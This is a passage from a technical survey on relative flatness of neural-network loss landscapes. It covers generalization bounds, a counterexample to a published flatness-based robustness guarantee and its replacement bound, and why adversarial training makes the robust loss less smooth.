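They do not cancel for a single example and a chosen direction, even at an exact minimum. Opazo gives a case with three training examples whose single feature equals 1. Two belong to class 1 and one to class 0. The best weights give class 1 a probability of 2/3, and the three examples' gradients cancel although none of them is zero. Lowering the feature of one class-1 example from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.0023, more than 400 times the average rise that Theorem 5 gives for $\delta=0.01$. Petzka and colleagues rule out such conflicting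 labels, but under cross-entropy every example with nonzero features still has a nonzero last-layer gradient, because finite logits never give a probability of exactly 1.

Locally constant labels are a natural assumption for images, because a tiny change to a picture of a cat should not make it a picture of a dog. The definition of an adversarial example also relies on this assumption. It can be relaxed to allow label changes that affect the average loss only by an amount of order $\delta^3$. In regression, the correct answer usually changes with the input. Petzka and colleagues show that this can add a term proportional to $\delta$, which is larger than the curvature term in $\delta^2$ when $\delta$ is small.

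The assumption is also stronger in feature space than for images, because it requires inputs with the same features to have the same label. If an attacker can alter a picture of a cat until its features match those of an ordinary picture of a dog, no labelling of feature space is correct for both pictures. The assumption can therefore fail for altered images even if it holds for natural ones.

Representativeness depends on the unknown distribution of new data. Petzka and colleagues bound it using kernel density estimation, which estimates a distribution by placing a small bump of probability around each data point. The resulting bound on the generalization gap is proportional to $n^{-2/(4+m)}$, and the proof sets the relative radius of the clouds to $\delta=n^{-1/(4+m)}$. For CIFAR-10, with $n=50{,}000$ training images and $m=512$ features, $\delta$ is about 0.98, so the radius of each cloud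 is almost the length of its feature vector. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.1 would take $10^{516}$ training images.

The two remaining premises, representative data and a small $\delta$, therefore conflict in high dimensions, at least in the general proof, which covers every distribution that meets mild smoothness conditions. Petzka and colleagues expect real data to be much more representative than in this worst case, but they could check this only on synthetic data.

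### Experiments on generalization

To test the premise about labels, Petzka and colleagues placed four Gaussian clusters, two for each class, in an eight-dimensional feature space. They trained a linear classifier on these features, used a random four-layer network as the feature extractor, and ran it backwards to find matching inputs. For each distance between the clusters, they generated 100 datasets of 500 training points and measured the correlation between relative sharpness and the generalization gap. The correlation was strong when the classes were far apart and vanished when they overlapped so much that nearby points often had different labels.

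The theory predicts this result, but the experiment did not isolate the label premise because, as Petzka and colleagues note, moving the clusters closer together also makes a random sample less representative. In a second synthetic experiment, they estimated representativeness by fitting a density to part of the sample and measuring its error on the rest. Adding this estimate to the curvature term gave a value close to the true generalization gap, although it was no longer a guaranteed bound.

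They then trained LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with different initializations, learning rates, batch sizes and optimizers. This gave 110 trained networks, each of which counted as converged once its average loss over a pass through the data fell below 0.1. Relative sharpness in the last layer correlated more strongly with the generalization gap than any of four rival measures:

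- the trace of the Hessian
- the Fisher-Rao norm, which combines curvature with the size of the weights
- a sharpness measure from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of randomly perturbed networks
- the norm of the weights

Petzka and colleagues also rescaled the layers of each network by random factors between 5 and 25. Relative sharpness and the Fisher-Rao norm did not change, while the other three measures lost much of their correlation with the gap. The Fisher-Rao norm had the weakest correlation before the rescaling, so a measure that rescaling does not affect is not necessarily predictive.

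Relative sharpness in another fully connected layer of LeNet5 also correlated strongly with the gap. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* does not test convolutional layers. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) derives a version of the measure for one type of convolutional network.

### Training for low relative sharpness

Adilova, Abourayya and colleagues (2023), in *FAM*, added relative sharpness to the training loss as a penalty. The name stands for flatness-aware minimization. SAM perturbs all the weights, whereas FAM needs the Hessian of only one layer, usually the last but one or the last. Even so, training could take 20% to 40% longer than with SAM or ordinary training. Test accuracies on unmodified images were as follows:

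| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | SAM | FAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.53% | 95.61% | 95.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | EfficientNet-B7, pretrained | 84.48% | 85.72% | 87.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | WideResNet-28-10 | 97.72% | 97.84% | 97.81% |
| FashionMNIST | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.57% | 94.99% | 94.6% |

The only large gain was on CIFAR-100, where Adilova and colleagues tuned each method's settings separately. They also fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, and average accuracy over five runs rose from 67.4% to 69.8%. They did not attack any of these networks, so the results do not show whether lower relative sharpness improves adversarial robustness.

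Another of their experiments shows how a model can become robust to feature changes without becoming more useful. A network compressed damaged skull scans into eight numbers and reconstructed complete skulls from them. The penalty raised the overlap with the true skulls from 0.646 to about 0.718. But Adilova and colleagues warn that with a strong penalty the network produced the same skull for every patient. Such a network is perfectly robust to changes in its features because it ignores them. With a milder penalty that they considered well chosen, the network scored almost the same, and its scores on two test sets with different kinds of damage were identical to four decimal places, so it may also have been ignoring its features.

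### Training for high relative sharpness

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) tried the opposite intervention in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*. They began with grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data long before it starts to generalize. In a small transformer learning modular addition, relative sharpness stayed high during memorization and fell steeply when accuracy on new examples began to rise.

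To test whether this link was causal, they rewarded sharpness during training. A ResNet trained this way on CIFAR-10 still reached nearly 100% training accuracy, but its validation accuracy stayed at about 60%, compared with 78% for ordinary training. When they removed the reward after 200 passes through the data, validation accuracy recovered to about 78% and measured sharpness fell from 2,210 to 1.9. A vision transformer on a 100-class subset of ImageNet lost about five percentage points and also recovered.

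Han and colleagues conclude that low relative sharpness is necessary for generalization, but in their own results with a reward one tenth as strong, the CIFAR-10 network remained sharp and its validation accuracy was only slightly below 78%. The recovery is also hard to attribute to flatness alone, because after removing the reward they raised the learning rate and introduced weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step.

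Their measurements and reward used the norm-times-trace proxy. In Opazo's modular-addition networks, this proxy was more than 100 times the exact relative sharpness. Opazo repeated the CIFAR-10 intervention and saw accuracy fall and recover similarly, but judged that the experiments did not settle whether low exact relative sharpness is necessary.

In Harwani (2026), *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, SAM without weight decay found by far the flattest solutions to modular addition, as measured by the largest Hessian eigenvalue. None of those 180 runs generalized, whereas 99% of 200 runs with weight decay did, despite ending at much sharper solutions. These results count against flatness in general as the cause of grokking, but less clearly against low relative sharpness, which also depends on the size of the weights.

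Harwani constructs two networks with the same Hessian trace but different relative sharpness. The inputs have $D$ coordinates, each 1 or $-1$, and the label is the product of the first two. One network memorizes the training set with a separate hidden neuron for each example. The other generalizes by using one neuron for each pattern of the first $C$ coordinates. Excluding the biases, the relative sharpness of the hidden layer is $D^2$ in the memorizing network and $CD$ in the generalizing one. With $D=20$ and $C=2$, the values are 400 and 40.

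Han and colleagues also prove that neural collapse can lead to low relative sharpness. Neural collapse is a state in which all training examples of a class have the same features and the classes are evenly spread out. In the proof, relative sharpness falls exponentially as the last layer's weights grow, while the features stay the same. This drop comes from rescaling the logits, so it does not make the network harder to attack. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) points out that the proof does not connect neural collapse to generalization either.

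### Random feature directions and worst input directions

Theorem 5 averages over random orthogonal matrices, so each feature vector moves in a uniformly random direction, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one. For a linear model with $m$ features and one output that fits the data exactly, the worst direction is along the weight vector. Moving the features in that direction increases the squared error $m$ times as much as a random move of the same length does on average. Petzka and colleagues also prove a version for the worst matrix $A$, but the same matrix still applies to every example.

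An attacker also has to change the input to change the features, but relative sharpness depends on the feature extractor only through the features of the training inputs. If every training input is a whole number, the extractors $\phi(x)=x$ and $\phi(x)=x+5\sin(2\pi x)$ give identical training features and, with the same later layers, identical relative sharpness. Moving an input from 1 to 1.05 changes the feature by 0.05 with the first extractor and by about 1.6 with the second.

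## Bounds on adversarial robustness from relative flatness

The theorem of Petzka and colleagues bounds the average rise in loss when features change at random. An attacker instead picks the worst change for each example and has to produce it by altering the input. Walter and colleagues extended the theory to such attacks in an October 2025 preprint, later presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their main claim is that a flat network's loss can rise only slightly within a certain radius of each input. In September 2026, Opazo published a counterexample to this claim and derived a replacement bound.

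### Robustness as a limit on the loss

Curvature describes how the loss changes, not which class has the highest logit, so Walter and colleagues define robustness by the loss. A network with weights $w$ is robust at an example $(x,y)$, with radius $\delta$ and tolerance $\tau$, if

$$L(w,x',y)-L(w,x,y)\le\tau\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\delta.$$

Here $\|x'-x\|$ is the Euclidean length of the input change, whereas most attacks on CIFAR-10 limit the largest change to any one colour value. Robustness on a dataset means robustness at every example in it, with the same $\delta$ and $\tau$.

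Under this definition, a perturbation can count as harmful even if it only makes the network less confident in a correct answer. Walter and colleagues connect the definition with misclassification by pointing out that with $k$ classes, a cross-entropy above $\ln k$ means that the correct class has a probability below $1/k$, so another class must have a higher one. But a guarantee would require the converse, that every misclassified input has a loss above $\ln k$, which is false. If a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51, the loss is 0.71, far below $\ln 10\approx2.30$. Loss robustness therefore rules out misclassification only if the clean loss plus $\tau$ stays below $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

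### From an input change to a weight change

Let $W$ again be the last layer's weight matrix, now with $k$ rows, one per class, and $m$ columns. Write $z=\phi(x)$ for the features of input $x$ and $p_1,\dots,p_k$ for the probabilities that the softmax function computes from the logits $Wz$. The argument makes two assumptions about the feature extractor $\phi$:

- It is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the input by some distance moves the features by at most $L$ times that distance.
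- Its feature vectors have length at least $r$.

An input change of length $\delta$ then moves the features by at most $L\delta$. Let $\Delta$ be the length of this feature change divided by the length of $z$, so that $\Delta\le L\delta/r$. Some orthogonal matrix $A$ rotates $z$ into the direction of the change, which gives

$$\phi(x')=z+\Delta Az,\qquad W\phi(x')=(W+\Delta WA)\,z.$$

For example, with $L=2$, $r=10$ and $\delta=0.5$, the features move by at most 1, or 10% of their norm. Keeping the original features and changing the last layer's weights by at most 10% of their norm can have the same effect on the output.

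As in the argument for the first layer, each attacked input needs its own weight change. Walter and colleagues avoid the factor of $n$ by using the curvature of that single example's loss instead of the average loss. Write $\ell(W)$ for this loss, $G$ for its gradient and $H$ for its Hessian with respect to $W$. A Taylor expansion gives

$$\ell(W+\Delta WA)=\ell(W)+\Delta\langle WA,G\rangle+\frac{\Delta^2}{2}\langle WA,H(WA)\rangle+R,$$

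where $R$ contains everything of third order and above. The gradient term is at most $\Delta\|W\|\|G\|$, where the norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The curvature term involves at most the largest eigenvalue of $H$. Under cross-entropy no eigenvalue of the last layer's Hessian is negative, so the largest one is at most their sum, the trace. The loss therefore rises by at most

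$$\Delta\|W\|\|G\|+\frac{\Delta^2}{2}\hat\kappa+R,\qquad \hat\kappa=\|W\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

The quantity $\hat\kappa$ is the norm-times-trace proxy, an upper bound on exact relative sharpness.

### The proxy in closed form

For cross-entropy, the block of the Hessian for classes $i$ and $j$ is $p_i(1-p_i)\,zz^\top$ if $i=j$ and $-p_ip_j\,zz^\top$ otherwise. Adding up the diagonal gives

$$\hat\kappa=\|W\|^2\;\sum_{j=1}^k p_j(1-p_j)\;\sum_{i=1}^m z_i^2.$$

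The three factors are the squared size of the weights, the network's uncertainty and the squared length of the feature vector, so the proxy takes little computation. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 10 classes and 512 features, the last layer's full Hessian has about 26 million entries, but the formula uses only the weights, the ten probabilities and the 512 features.

The formula does not include the correct label. With two classes, the uncertainty factor is 0.5 when both are equally likely and about 0.02 when one has a probability of 0.99, whether or not that class is correct. Walter and colleagues use this to explain why, in their experiments, attacks often end at inputs where the loss is flat and the network is confidently wrong.

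The proxy is simpler than exact relative sharpness because it ignores how the rows of $W$ relate to one another. *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, notes that the proxy also changes when single neurons are rescaled.

### The published guarantee

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so Walter and colleagues drop the gradient term. To limit the remainder, they assume that inputs have length at most 1 and that a zero input gives features close to zero. The features then have length at most about $L$, and the proof limits the third derivatives to $kmL^3/4$. Substituting $\Delta=L\delta/r$ gives their Proposition 8, which limits the rise in loss to

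$$\frac{L^2\delta^2}{2r^2}\,\hat\kappa+\frac{kmL^6\delta^3}{24r^3}.$$

Three of the six factors of $L$ in the second term come from $\Delta^3$, and three from the size of the features. Proposition 9 sets this expression equal to the tolerance $\tau$ and solves for the radius $\delta$. As $\hat\kappa$ approaches zero, only the cubic term remains, and the radius approaches

$$\frac rL\left(\frac{24\,\tau}{kmL^3}\right)^{1/3}.$$

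A flatter loss therefore enlarges the certified radius, but only up to a finite limit. This is the mathematical basis for the paper's conclusion that flatness gives local but not global robustness.

The preprint's formula for the radius at other values of $\hat\kappa$ is wrong because the proof divides the cubic equation by the coefficient of the squared term instead of the cubed one. The resulting summary has a term proportional to $rkmL^2/\hat\kappa$, which grows without bound as $\hat\kappa$ falls and would imply that a more sensitive feature extractor makes a network more robust. Solving the equation directly gives a radius of about $(r/L)\sqrt{2\tau/\hat\kappa}$ when the curvature term dominates, so halving $\hat\kappa$ increases the radius by about 41%. The finite limit follows from Proposition 8 and is not affected by the error.

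Proposition 9 also covers a whole dataset, but the bound then requires the value of $\hat\kappa$ at the sharpest example. The average over the dataset can be up to $n$ times smaller than this value, so using the average would bring back the factor of $n$.

### The missing gradient term

Proposition 8 assumes that the weights minimize the loss of the example in question, but Proposition 9 assumes only that they minimize the average loss. For one example, the gradient has norm

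$$\|G\|=\|p-e_y\|\,\|z\|,$$

where $e_y$ is the vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Under cross-entropy this norm is never zero for an example with nonzero features, so no such example meets the premise of Proposition 8.

Omitting the gradient term still matters after more training. Suppose there are two classes and the wrong one has probability $q$. Then $\|p-e_y\|=\sqrt2\,q$, and the uncertainty factor in $\hat\kappa$ is $2q(1-q)$. As training drives $q$ toward zero, both shrink roughly in proportion to $q$, so the gradient term shrinks along with the curvature term that the proof keeps. For small enough perturbations, the gradient term is always larger, because it is proportional to $\Delta$ and the curvature term is proportional to $\Delta^2$.

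Opazo's counterexample uses the three conflicting training examples from the previous section, two of class 1 and one of class 0. The only feature is the input itself. Setting the weights to 0 for class 0 and $\ln2\approx0.693$ for class 1 gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, which minimizes the average loss, although no single example's gradient is zero.

Now lower the input of a class-1 example from 1 to 0.99. Inputs lie between 0.99 and 1, so $L=1$ and $r=0.99$, and there are $k=2$ classes and $m=1$ feature. The proxy is $\hat\kappa=0.480\times\tfrac49=0.2135$. The formula in Proposition 8 then allows a rise in loss of

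$$\frac{0.01^2}{2\times0.99^2}\times0.2135+\frac{2\times0.01^3}{24\times0.99^3}\approx0.0000110.$$

The loss rises from 0.4055 to 0.4078, an increase of 0.00232, which is more than 210 times the bound. Almost all of this increase comes from the gradient. The slope of the loss with respect to the feature is $-\tfrac13\ln2$, so a change of $-0.01$ raises the loss by 0.00231. Restoring the gradient term increases the bound to about 0.0033, which exceeds the actual increase.

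The certified radius also fails. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the published formula gives a radius of 0.0299, but the change of 0.01, well within that radius, raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance.

To see whether the missing term matters in real networks, Opazo trained five ResNets on CIFAR-10. For each network and each of 2,048 test images, Opazo moved the last layer's features in the direction that raises the loss fastest and compared the rise in loss with the curvature term $\tfrac12\Delta^2\hat\kappa$.

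| Feature change, relative to the length of the feature vector | Cases in which the loss rose by more than the curvature term | Median ratio of gradient term to curvature term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100% | 1,060 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 106 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10.6 |
| 0.003 | 100% | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 98.3% | 1.06 |

Choosing a radius from the curvature term alone, for a tolerance of 0.1, gave a false guarantee in 24% of cases. The network was not trained on the test images, so their gradients may be larger than those of the training images that Proposition 9 covers. Opazo also changed the features directly, and an attacker might not be able to produce the same features by changing an image. Still, the experiment shows that the gradient term is large enough to matter in trained networks, not just in an artificial example with conflicting labels.

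### The sensitivity of the feature extractor

Even if the gradient were zero, the guarantee would depend heavily on $L$. Computing this constant exactly for a whole network is NP-hard, so Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared a lower bound, the largest input gradient found on a set of images, with an upper bound, the product of all the layers' largest stretching factors. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude.

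The true value near real data is probably much closer to the lower bound. In a two-dimensional problem where Khromov and Singh could sample the whole input region densely, the lower bound was 136, the sampled maximum 144 and the upper bound 389. On ImageNet, they mixed the 1,000 images with the largest gradients and found that the gradients at the mixtures were less than twice those at the training images. These local values are the relevant ones because the proof of Proposition 8 needs $L$ only near the attacked input. But a lower bound cannot certify robustness, because a steeper point may lie between the samples.

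$L$ also tends to grow during training. In a small fully connected network, Khromov and Singh's lower bound rose from 0.37 to 19.4 over 50,000 passes through the data. If the $L$ of a feature extractor grew by the same factor, the cubic term in Proposition 8, which contains $L^6$, would become about 20 billion times larger.

For CIFAR-10, we can satisfy the assumption that inputs have length at most 1 by scaling colour values to lie between 0 and 1 and dividing them by $\sqrt{3072}$, about 55. An attack with the usual limit of 8/255 then changes the input by a length of up to 0.031. With 10 classes, 512 features and a tolerance of 0.1, the limiting radius is $0.078\,r/L^2$. Features have length at most $L$, so $r$ is at most $L$ and the radius is at most $0.078/L$. Even a perfectly flat loss would therefore certify robustness to this attack only if $L$ were below about 2.5, and dividing the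 inputs by 55 multiplies $L$ by 55.

In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter and colleagues name the difficulty of computing $L$ as a limitation, and they do not present the bound as a tight practical guarantee.

### The size of the remainder

Restoring the gradient does not fix the preprint's bound on the remainder, which uses $\Delta$ as the norm of the weight change $\Delta WA$ in the proof. That norm is $\Delta\|W\|$, so the third-order term should contain $\|W\|^3$, just as the curvature term contains $\|W\|^2$.

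The omission matters when the weights are large. For example, suppose a network uses its two inputs directly as features, and its logits are 100 times the inputs. At $x=(0.8,0.6)$ the logits are 80 and 60, so the network is almost certain of class 1. The loss is about $2\times10^{-9}$ and the proxy $\hat\kappa$ is about 0.00008. Changing the input to $(0.6,0.8)$, a distance of 0.28, swaps the logits and raises the loss to 20. With $L=r=1$, the formula in Proposition 8 bounds the increase at only 0.004, and the gradient term would add only about $10^{-7}$. Multiplying the remainder by $\|W\|^3$, about 2.8 million, makes the inequality true again, but the bound is then over 10,000.

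With this correction, the limiting radius in Proposition 9 must also be divided by $\|W\|$. Scaling up the logits of a correctly classified example sends $\hat\kappa$ toward zero while $\|W\|$ keeps growing. The corrected radius therefore eventually shrinks as this scaling flattens the network, whereas the published radius approaches a fixed positive value.

### Can the last layer stand for the whole network?

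Walter and colleagues measure sharpness only in the last layer and argue that all curvature in earlier layers comes from there. In a network of linear layers and ReLU units, let $H^l$ be the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs of the ReLU units in layer $l$, and let $D_l$ be a diagonal matrix with 1 for each active unit and 0 for each inactive one. Linear layers and ReLU units have no curvature of their own, except at the point where a ReLU unit switches on, so the chain rule gives

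$$H^{l-1}=W_l^\top D_lH^lD_lW_l.$$

If the Hessian with respect to the logits is exactly zero, the Hessians in all earlier layers are zero too, and so is the curvature in each layer's own weights.

Walter and colleagues also infer that any Hessian-based measure of sharpness is largest in the last layer, but this does not follow. Each step back through the network multiplies the curvature by the weights twice, so a single weight of 10 makes it 100 times larger. In their measurements of a WideResNet, relative sharpness is in the tens in the last layer and in the hundreds or more in several earlier layers. The curves have a similar shape in all five layers, which supports using the last layer to track changes in sharpness, but not to measure the network's overall sharpness.

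Curvature can also arise from changing two layers together. If the output is $f=w_2w_1x$ and the loss is $\ell(f)$, the mixed second derivative with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$ is

$$\ell''(f)\,w_1w_2x^2+\ell'(f)\,x.$$

When the network is confidently wrong, $\ell''$ is close to zero but $\ell'$ is not. The loss is then flat in each layer separately, but it curves when both layers change together. The proof avoids this case by assuming a minimum where the gradient is zero.

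In a footnote, Walter and colleagues exempt transformers because attention layers can add curvature. Attention also complicates the Lipschitz assumption. Khromov and Singh point out that a standard attention layer has no finite $L$ unless something limits the size of its inputs. Proposition 8 needs only the last layer's curvature and $L$, so it does not rely on the claim about earlier layers. That claim matters for treating the last layer's sharpness as a property of the whole network.

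### Adding one vector to every class row

Opazo's other criticism is of the proxy itself. Adding the same vector $v$ to every row of $W$ adds $\langle v,z\rangle$ to every logit. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. Exact relative sharpness also stays the same, because for one example it is $\|z\|^2$ times the variance of the rows of $W$, and shifting every row by $v$ does not change that variance. But the proxy contains $\|W\|^2$, which we can make as large as we like by choosing a large $v$.

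In the counterexample, the weights $(0,0.693)$ give an exact relative sharpness of 0.107 and a proxy of 0.214. Adding 10 to both weights leaves the exact relative sharpness at 0.107 but raises the proxy to 95. A looser upper bound is still valid, so this dependence on $v$ would not by itself make a robustness guarantee false. But the guarantee would give different radii for two networks that always make the same predictions.

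Subtracting the average row from every row gives the smallest proxy among all equivalent weight matrices. In Opazo's CIFAR-10 ResNets, the uncentred proxy started about 10% above the centred one, and weight decay brought the two together. Statisticians often subtract one class's row instead, which sets that row to zero. Averaged over the choice of class, this gives exactly twice the centred proxy. The centred proxy can still be inaccurate, since Opazo found the hundredfold excess in the modular-addition networks after centring.

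The dependence on $v$ is more serious when the proxy is used as a training penalty. Han and colleagues rewarded sharpness by subtracting a multiple of the proxy from the loss. Opazo copied each of 45 trained models, giving the copy a shifted $W$ and a proxy 100 times larger, and trained both versions for one identical step with this reward. The two versions in every pair then made different predictions, whereas pairs trained with the centred proxy still agreed. With three or more classes, adjusting the strength of the reward generally cannot remove the difference. The reward also makes any average row grow, which does not affect predictions. In five long repeats of the CIFAR-10 intervention, the uncentred reward kept accuracy an average of 10.6 percentage points below that of ordinary training until Opazo removed it. Three runs memorized the training set but fell short of the ten-point gap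 in test accuracy that Opazo required, and the other two reached the gap without memorizing. The results therefore do not consistently reproduce delayed generalization.

### Opazo's replacement bound

Opazo's bound keeps the gradient and limits the curvature in a different way. Let $g=W^\top(p-e_y)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and let $D$ be the largest distance between any two rows of $W$. For any feature change $d$, the loss rises by at most

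$$\|g\|\,\|d\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\|d\|^2.$$

To derive the second term, consider the curvature of the loss along a direction $u$ of length 1. It equals the variance of $\langle u,w_j\rangle$ when we draw class $j$ with probability $p_j$. These values span a range of at most $D$, and a quantity with that range has a variance of at most $D^2/4$. This limit holds at every point between $z$ and $z+d$, so there is no third-order remainder. Solving for the size of $d$ gives a certified radius in feature space of

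$$\rho=\frac{2\tau}{\|g\|+\sqrt{\|g\|^2+D^2\tau/2}}.$$

In the counterexample, $\|g\|=0.231$ and $D=0.693$. For a change of 0.01, the bound is 0.0023165, just above the true rise of 0.0023158. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the radius is 0.00043, about a seventieth of the false radius.

The bound requires a linear last layer with softmax and cross-entropy, and we can compute all its terms from the weights, the probabilities and the correct label. The weights do not have to be at a minimum, and the bound does not require a lower limit on feature length or an upper limit on input size. Adding the same vector to every class row does not change it. To convert the radius into an input radius, we must still divide it by a reliable upper bound on $L$, and finding one remains the main practical obstacle.

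On the CIFAR-10 ResNets, the bound held in all 71,680 measurements. It was nearly exact for very small changes. When the features moved by 0.001% of their length, the median bound was 1.04 times the true rise. At 1%, it was 38 times the true rise.

### What survives of the original argument

Several steps remain valid despite the counterexample. An input change corresponds to a change in the last layer's weights of relative size at most $L\delta/r$. The closed form for the proxy is correct, and so is the Taylor inequality if it includes the gradient and a valid bound on the remainder. Proposition 9 is false as stated. Proposition 8 is vacuously true, because under cross-entropy no example with nonzero features meets its premise. As of early December 2026, Walter and colleagues do not appear to have published a response.

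A weaker version of their conclusion also holds. The replacement bound contains no measure of flatness, but flatness can limit its gradient term. Suppose the correct class has a probability $p_y$ of at least one half. Then $1-p_y$ is at most $\sum_jp_j(1-p_j)$, the uncertainty factor in the proxy. The gradient $g$ is a sum of differences between rows of $W$, with weights that add up to $1-p_y$, so

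$$\|g\|\le D(1-p_y)\le\frac{D\,\hat\kappa}{\|W\|^2\|z\|^2}.$$

When the proxy is small relative to $\|W\|^2\|z\|^2$, the loss on a correctly classified example therefore rises slowly at first in every feature direction. This supports the claim that flatness gives some local robustness, though only in feature space and only because the network is confident on flat examples. The second term of the bound, $D^2\|d\|^2/8$, does not shrink as the proxy shrinks.

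For misclassification, as opposed to a rise in loss, the exact distance in feature space has a simple formula. A correctly classified example changes class when its features move by

$$\min_{j\ne y}\frac{\langle w_y-w_j,\,z\rangle}{\|w_y-w_j\|}.$$

Multiplying $W$ by a constant scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so this distance stays the same. In the example with logits of 80 and 60, it is 0.14. Dividing both logits by 100 makes the loss much less flat at that input but leaves the distance at 0.14.

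## Why adversarial training sharpens the loss in weight space

The bounds in the last three sections concern the clean loss. Adversarial training minimizes the robust loss, and claim (b) is that flatness in this loss shrinks the robust generalization gap. The robust loss tends to be less smooth than the clean loss because the worst-case input changes whenever the weights do.

### Jumps in the gradient

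For one example, let $L_\epsilon(w)$ be the robust loss, the maximum of $L(w,x',y)$ over inputs $x'$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Where a single input $x'$ attains this maximum, the gradient of $L_\epsilon$ is the ordinary weight gradient at that input. Moving the weights from $w_1$ to $w_2$ changes this gradient directly, and also indirectly by moving the worst-case input from $x_1'$ to $x_2'$. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, assume that the weight gradient of the clean loss changes by at most $C_{ww}$ per unit of weight change and $C_{wx}$ per unit of input change. Adding and subtracting the gradient at $w_2$ and $x_1'$ gives

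$$\|\nabla L_\epsilon(w_1)-\nabla L_\epsilon(w_2)\|\le C_{ww}\|w_1-w_2\|+C_{wx}\|x_1'-x_2'\|\le C_{ww}\|w_1-w_2\|+2\epsilon C_{wx}.$$

The last step holds because both inputs lie within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so they are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. As the two weight vectors approach each other, the first term goes to zero but $2\epsilon C_{wx}$ remains, so the gradient may jump.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight, the input $x=1$ and the clean loss $\log(1+e^{wx})$. The attacker raises the input when $w$ is positive and lowers it when $w$ is negative, so the robust loss is $\log(1+e^{w+\epsilon|w|})$. At $w=0$ the clean loss has a slope of 0.5, but the slope of the robust loss jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 if $\epsilon=0.6$, and from $-0.1$ to 1.1 if $\epsilon=1.2$. The jump equals $\epsilon$, which is the most the bound allows, since $C_{wx}$ is 0.5 at $w=0$. When $\epsilon=1.2$,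 this kink is also the minimum, so the best model gives the same output for every input. Liu and colleagues prove that this happens for any linear classifier if the radius is large enough.

The gradient shrinks toward zero near a smooth minimum, but it may not near a kink. Liu and colleagues found that over the last 2,000 updates of training on CIFAR-10, the gradient was almost zero in ordinary training and grew with the attack radius $\epsilon$ in adversarial training. ReLU networks violate the paper's smoothness assumption even without an attack, but Liu and colleagues argue that the possible change in the gradient still grows with $\epsilon$.

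### When the robust loss is smooth

The bound allows the gradient to jump but does not prove that it does. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) point out in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* that the bound treats $x_1'$ and $x_2'$ as unrelated, although both are worst-case inputs for nearly the same network. If the worst-case input moves by at most $C$ per unit of weight change, the derivation above shows that the gradient changes by at most $C_{ww}+C\,C_{wx}$ per unit, so the robust loss is smooth.

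For a linear classifier with labels $y=\pm1$, the answer depends on how the attack is constrained. The worst input is $x-y\epsilon w/\|w\|_2$ if the attacker may move a Euclidean distance $\epsilon$, and $x-y\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ under the $\ell_\infty$ constraint. The robust losses are

$$\log\left(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x+\epsilon\|w\|_2}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\log\left(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x+\epsilon\|w\|_1}\right).$$

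The Euclidean version has a kink only at $w=0$, while the $\ell_\infty$ version has one wherever any single weight is zero, because the attack on that coordinate reverses when the weight changes sign. Moving the weights from $(1,0.01)$ to $(1,-0.01)$ shifts the Euclidean attack by about $0.02\epsilon$ and the $\ell_\infty$ attack by $2\epsilon$.

*On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) gives the robust loss for linear regression under the $\ell_\infty$ constraint as $(|w^\top x-y|+\epsilon\|w\|_1)^2$. This loss also has a kink where the model fits the example exactly, which is the point ordinary training moves toward. More generally, when the loss on an example is almost flat in the input, no attack direction raises it much more than any other, so a tiny weight change can redirect the attack.

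Deep networks have no such formulas, so Kanai and colleagues study how a local maximum of the loss over allowed inputs moves with the weights. They distinguish two cases:

- If the maximum lies strictly inside the allowed region, the input gradient there is zero. Suppose the loss curves downward in every input direction with curvature at least $c$. The maximum then moves by at most $C_{wx}/c$ per unit of weight change, and the robust loss is locally smooth with constant $C_{ww}+C_{wx}^2/c$.
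- If the maximum lies on the boundary, a similar result holds for the Euclidean constraint. The proof fails for the more common $\ell_\infty$ constraint, because that norm is not twice differentiable.

Both results follow a single local maximum as the weights change. If a weight change makes a different maximum the highest, the worst-case input jumps even under the Euclidean constraint. PGD itself can also cause jumps because it uses the sign of each coordinate of the input gradient, which flips when the coordinate crosses zero. Kanai and colleagues attribute PGD's jumps to its projection step, but that step clips each coordinate to an interval, which is a continuous operation.

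The theory was checked by plotting the robust loss of two-weight models under input perturbations of radius 0.6. The linear model's loss had kinks at the locations given by the formulas. A nonlinear model's loss was smooth over a larger area under the Euclidean constraint than under the $\ell_\infty$ constraint. The $\ell_\infty$ loss was smooth in a region where the worst input lay in the interior of the allowed square.

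They then tried EntropySGD, a training method that in effect averages over nearby weights. They proved that it smooths any non-negative loss. On CIFAR-10, it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from 48.0% to 49.2%, and that of a WideResNet from 51.9% to 53.3%. EntropySGD was designed to find flat minima, so these gains could come from flatness as well as smoothness.

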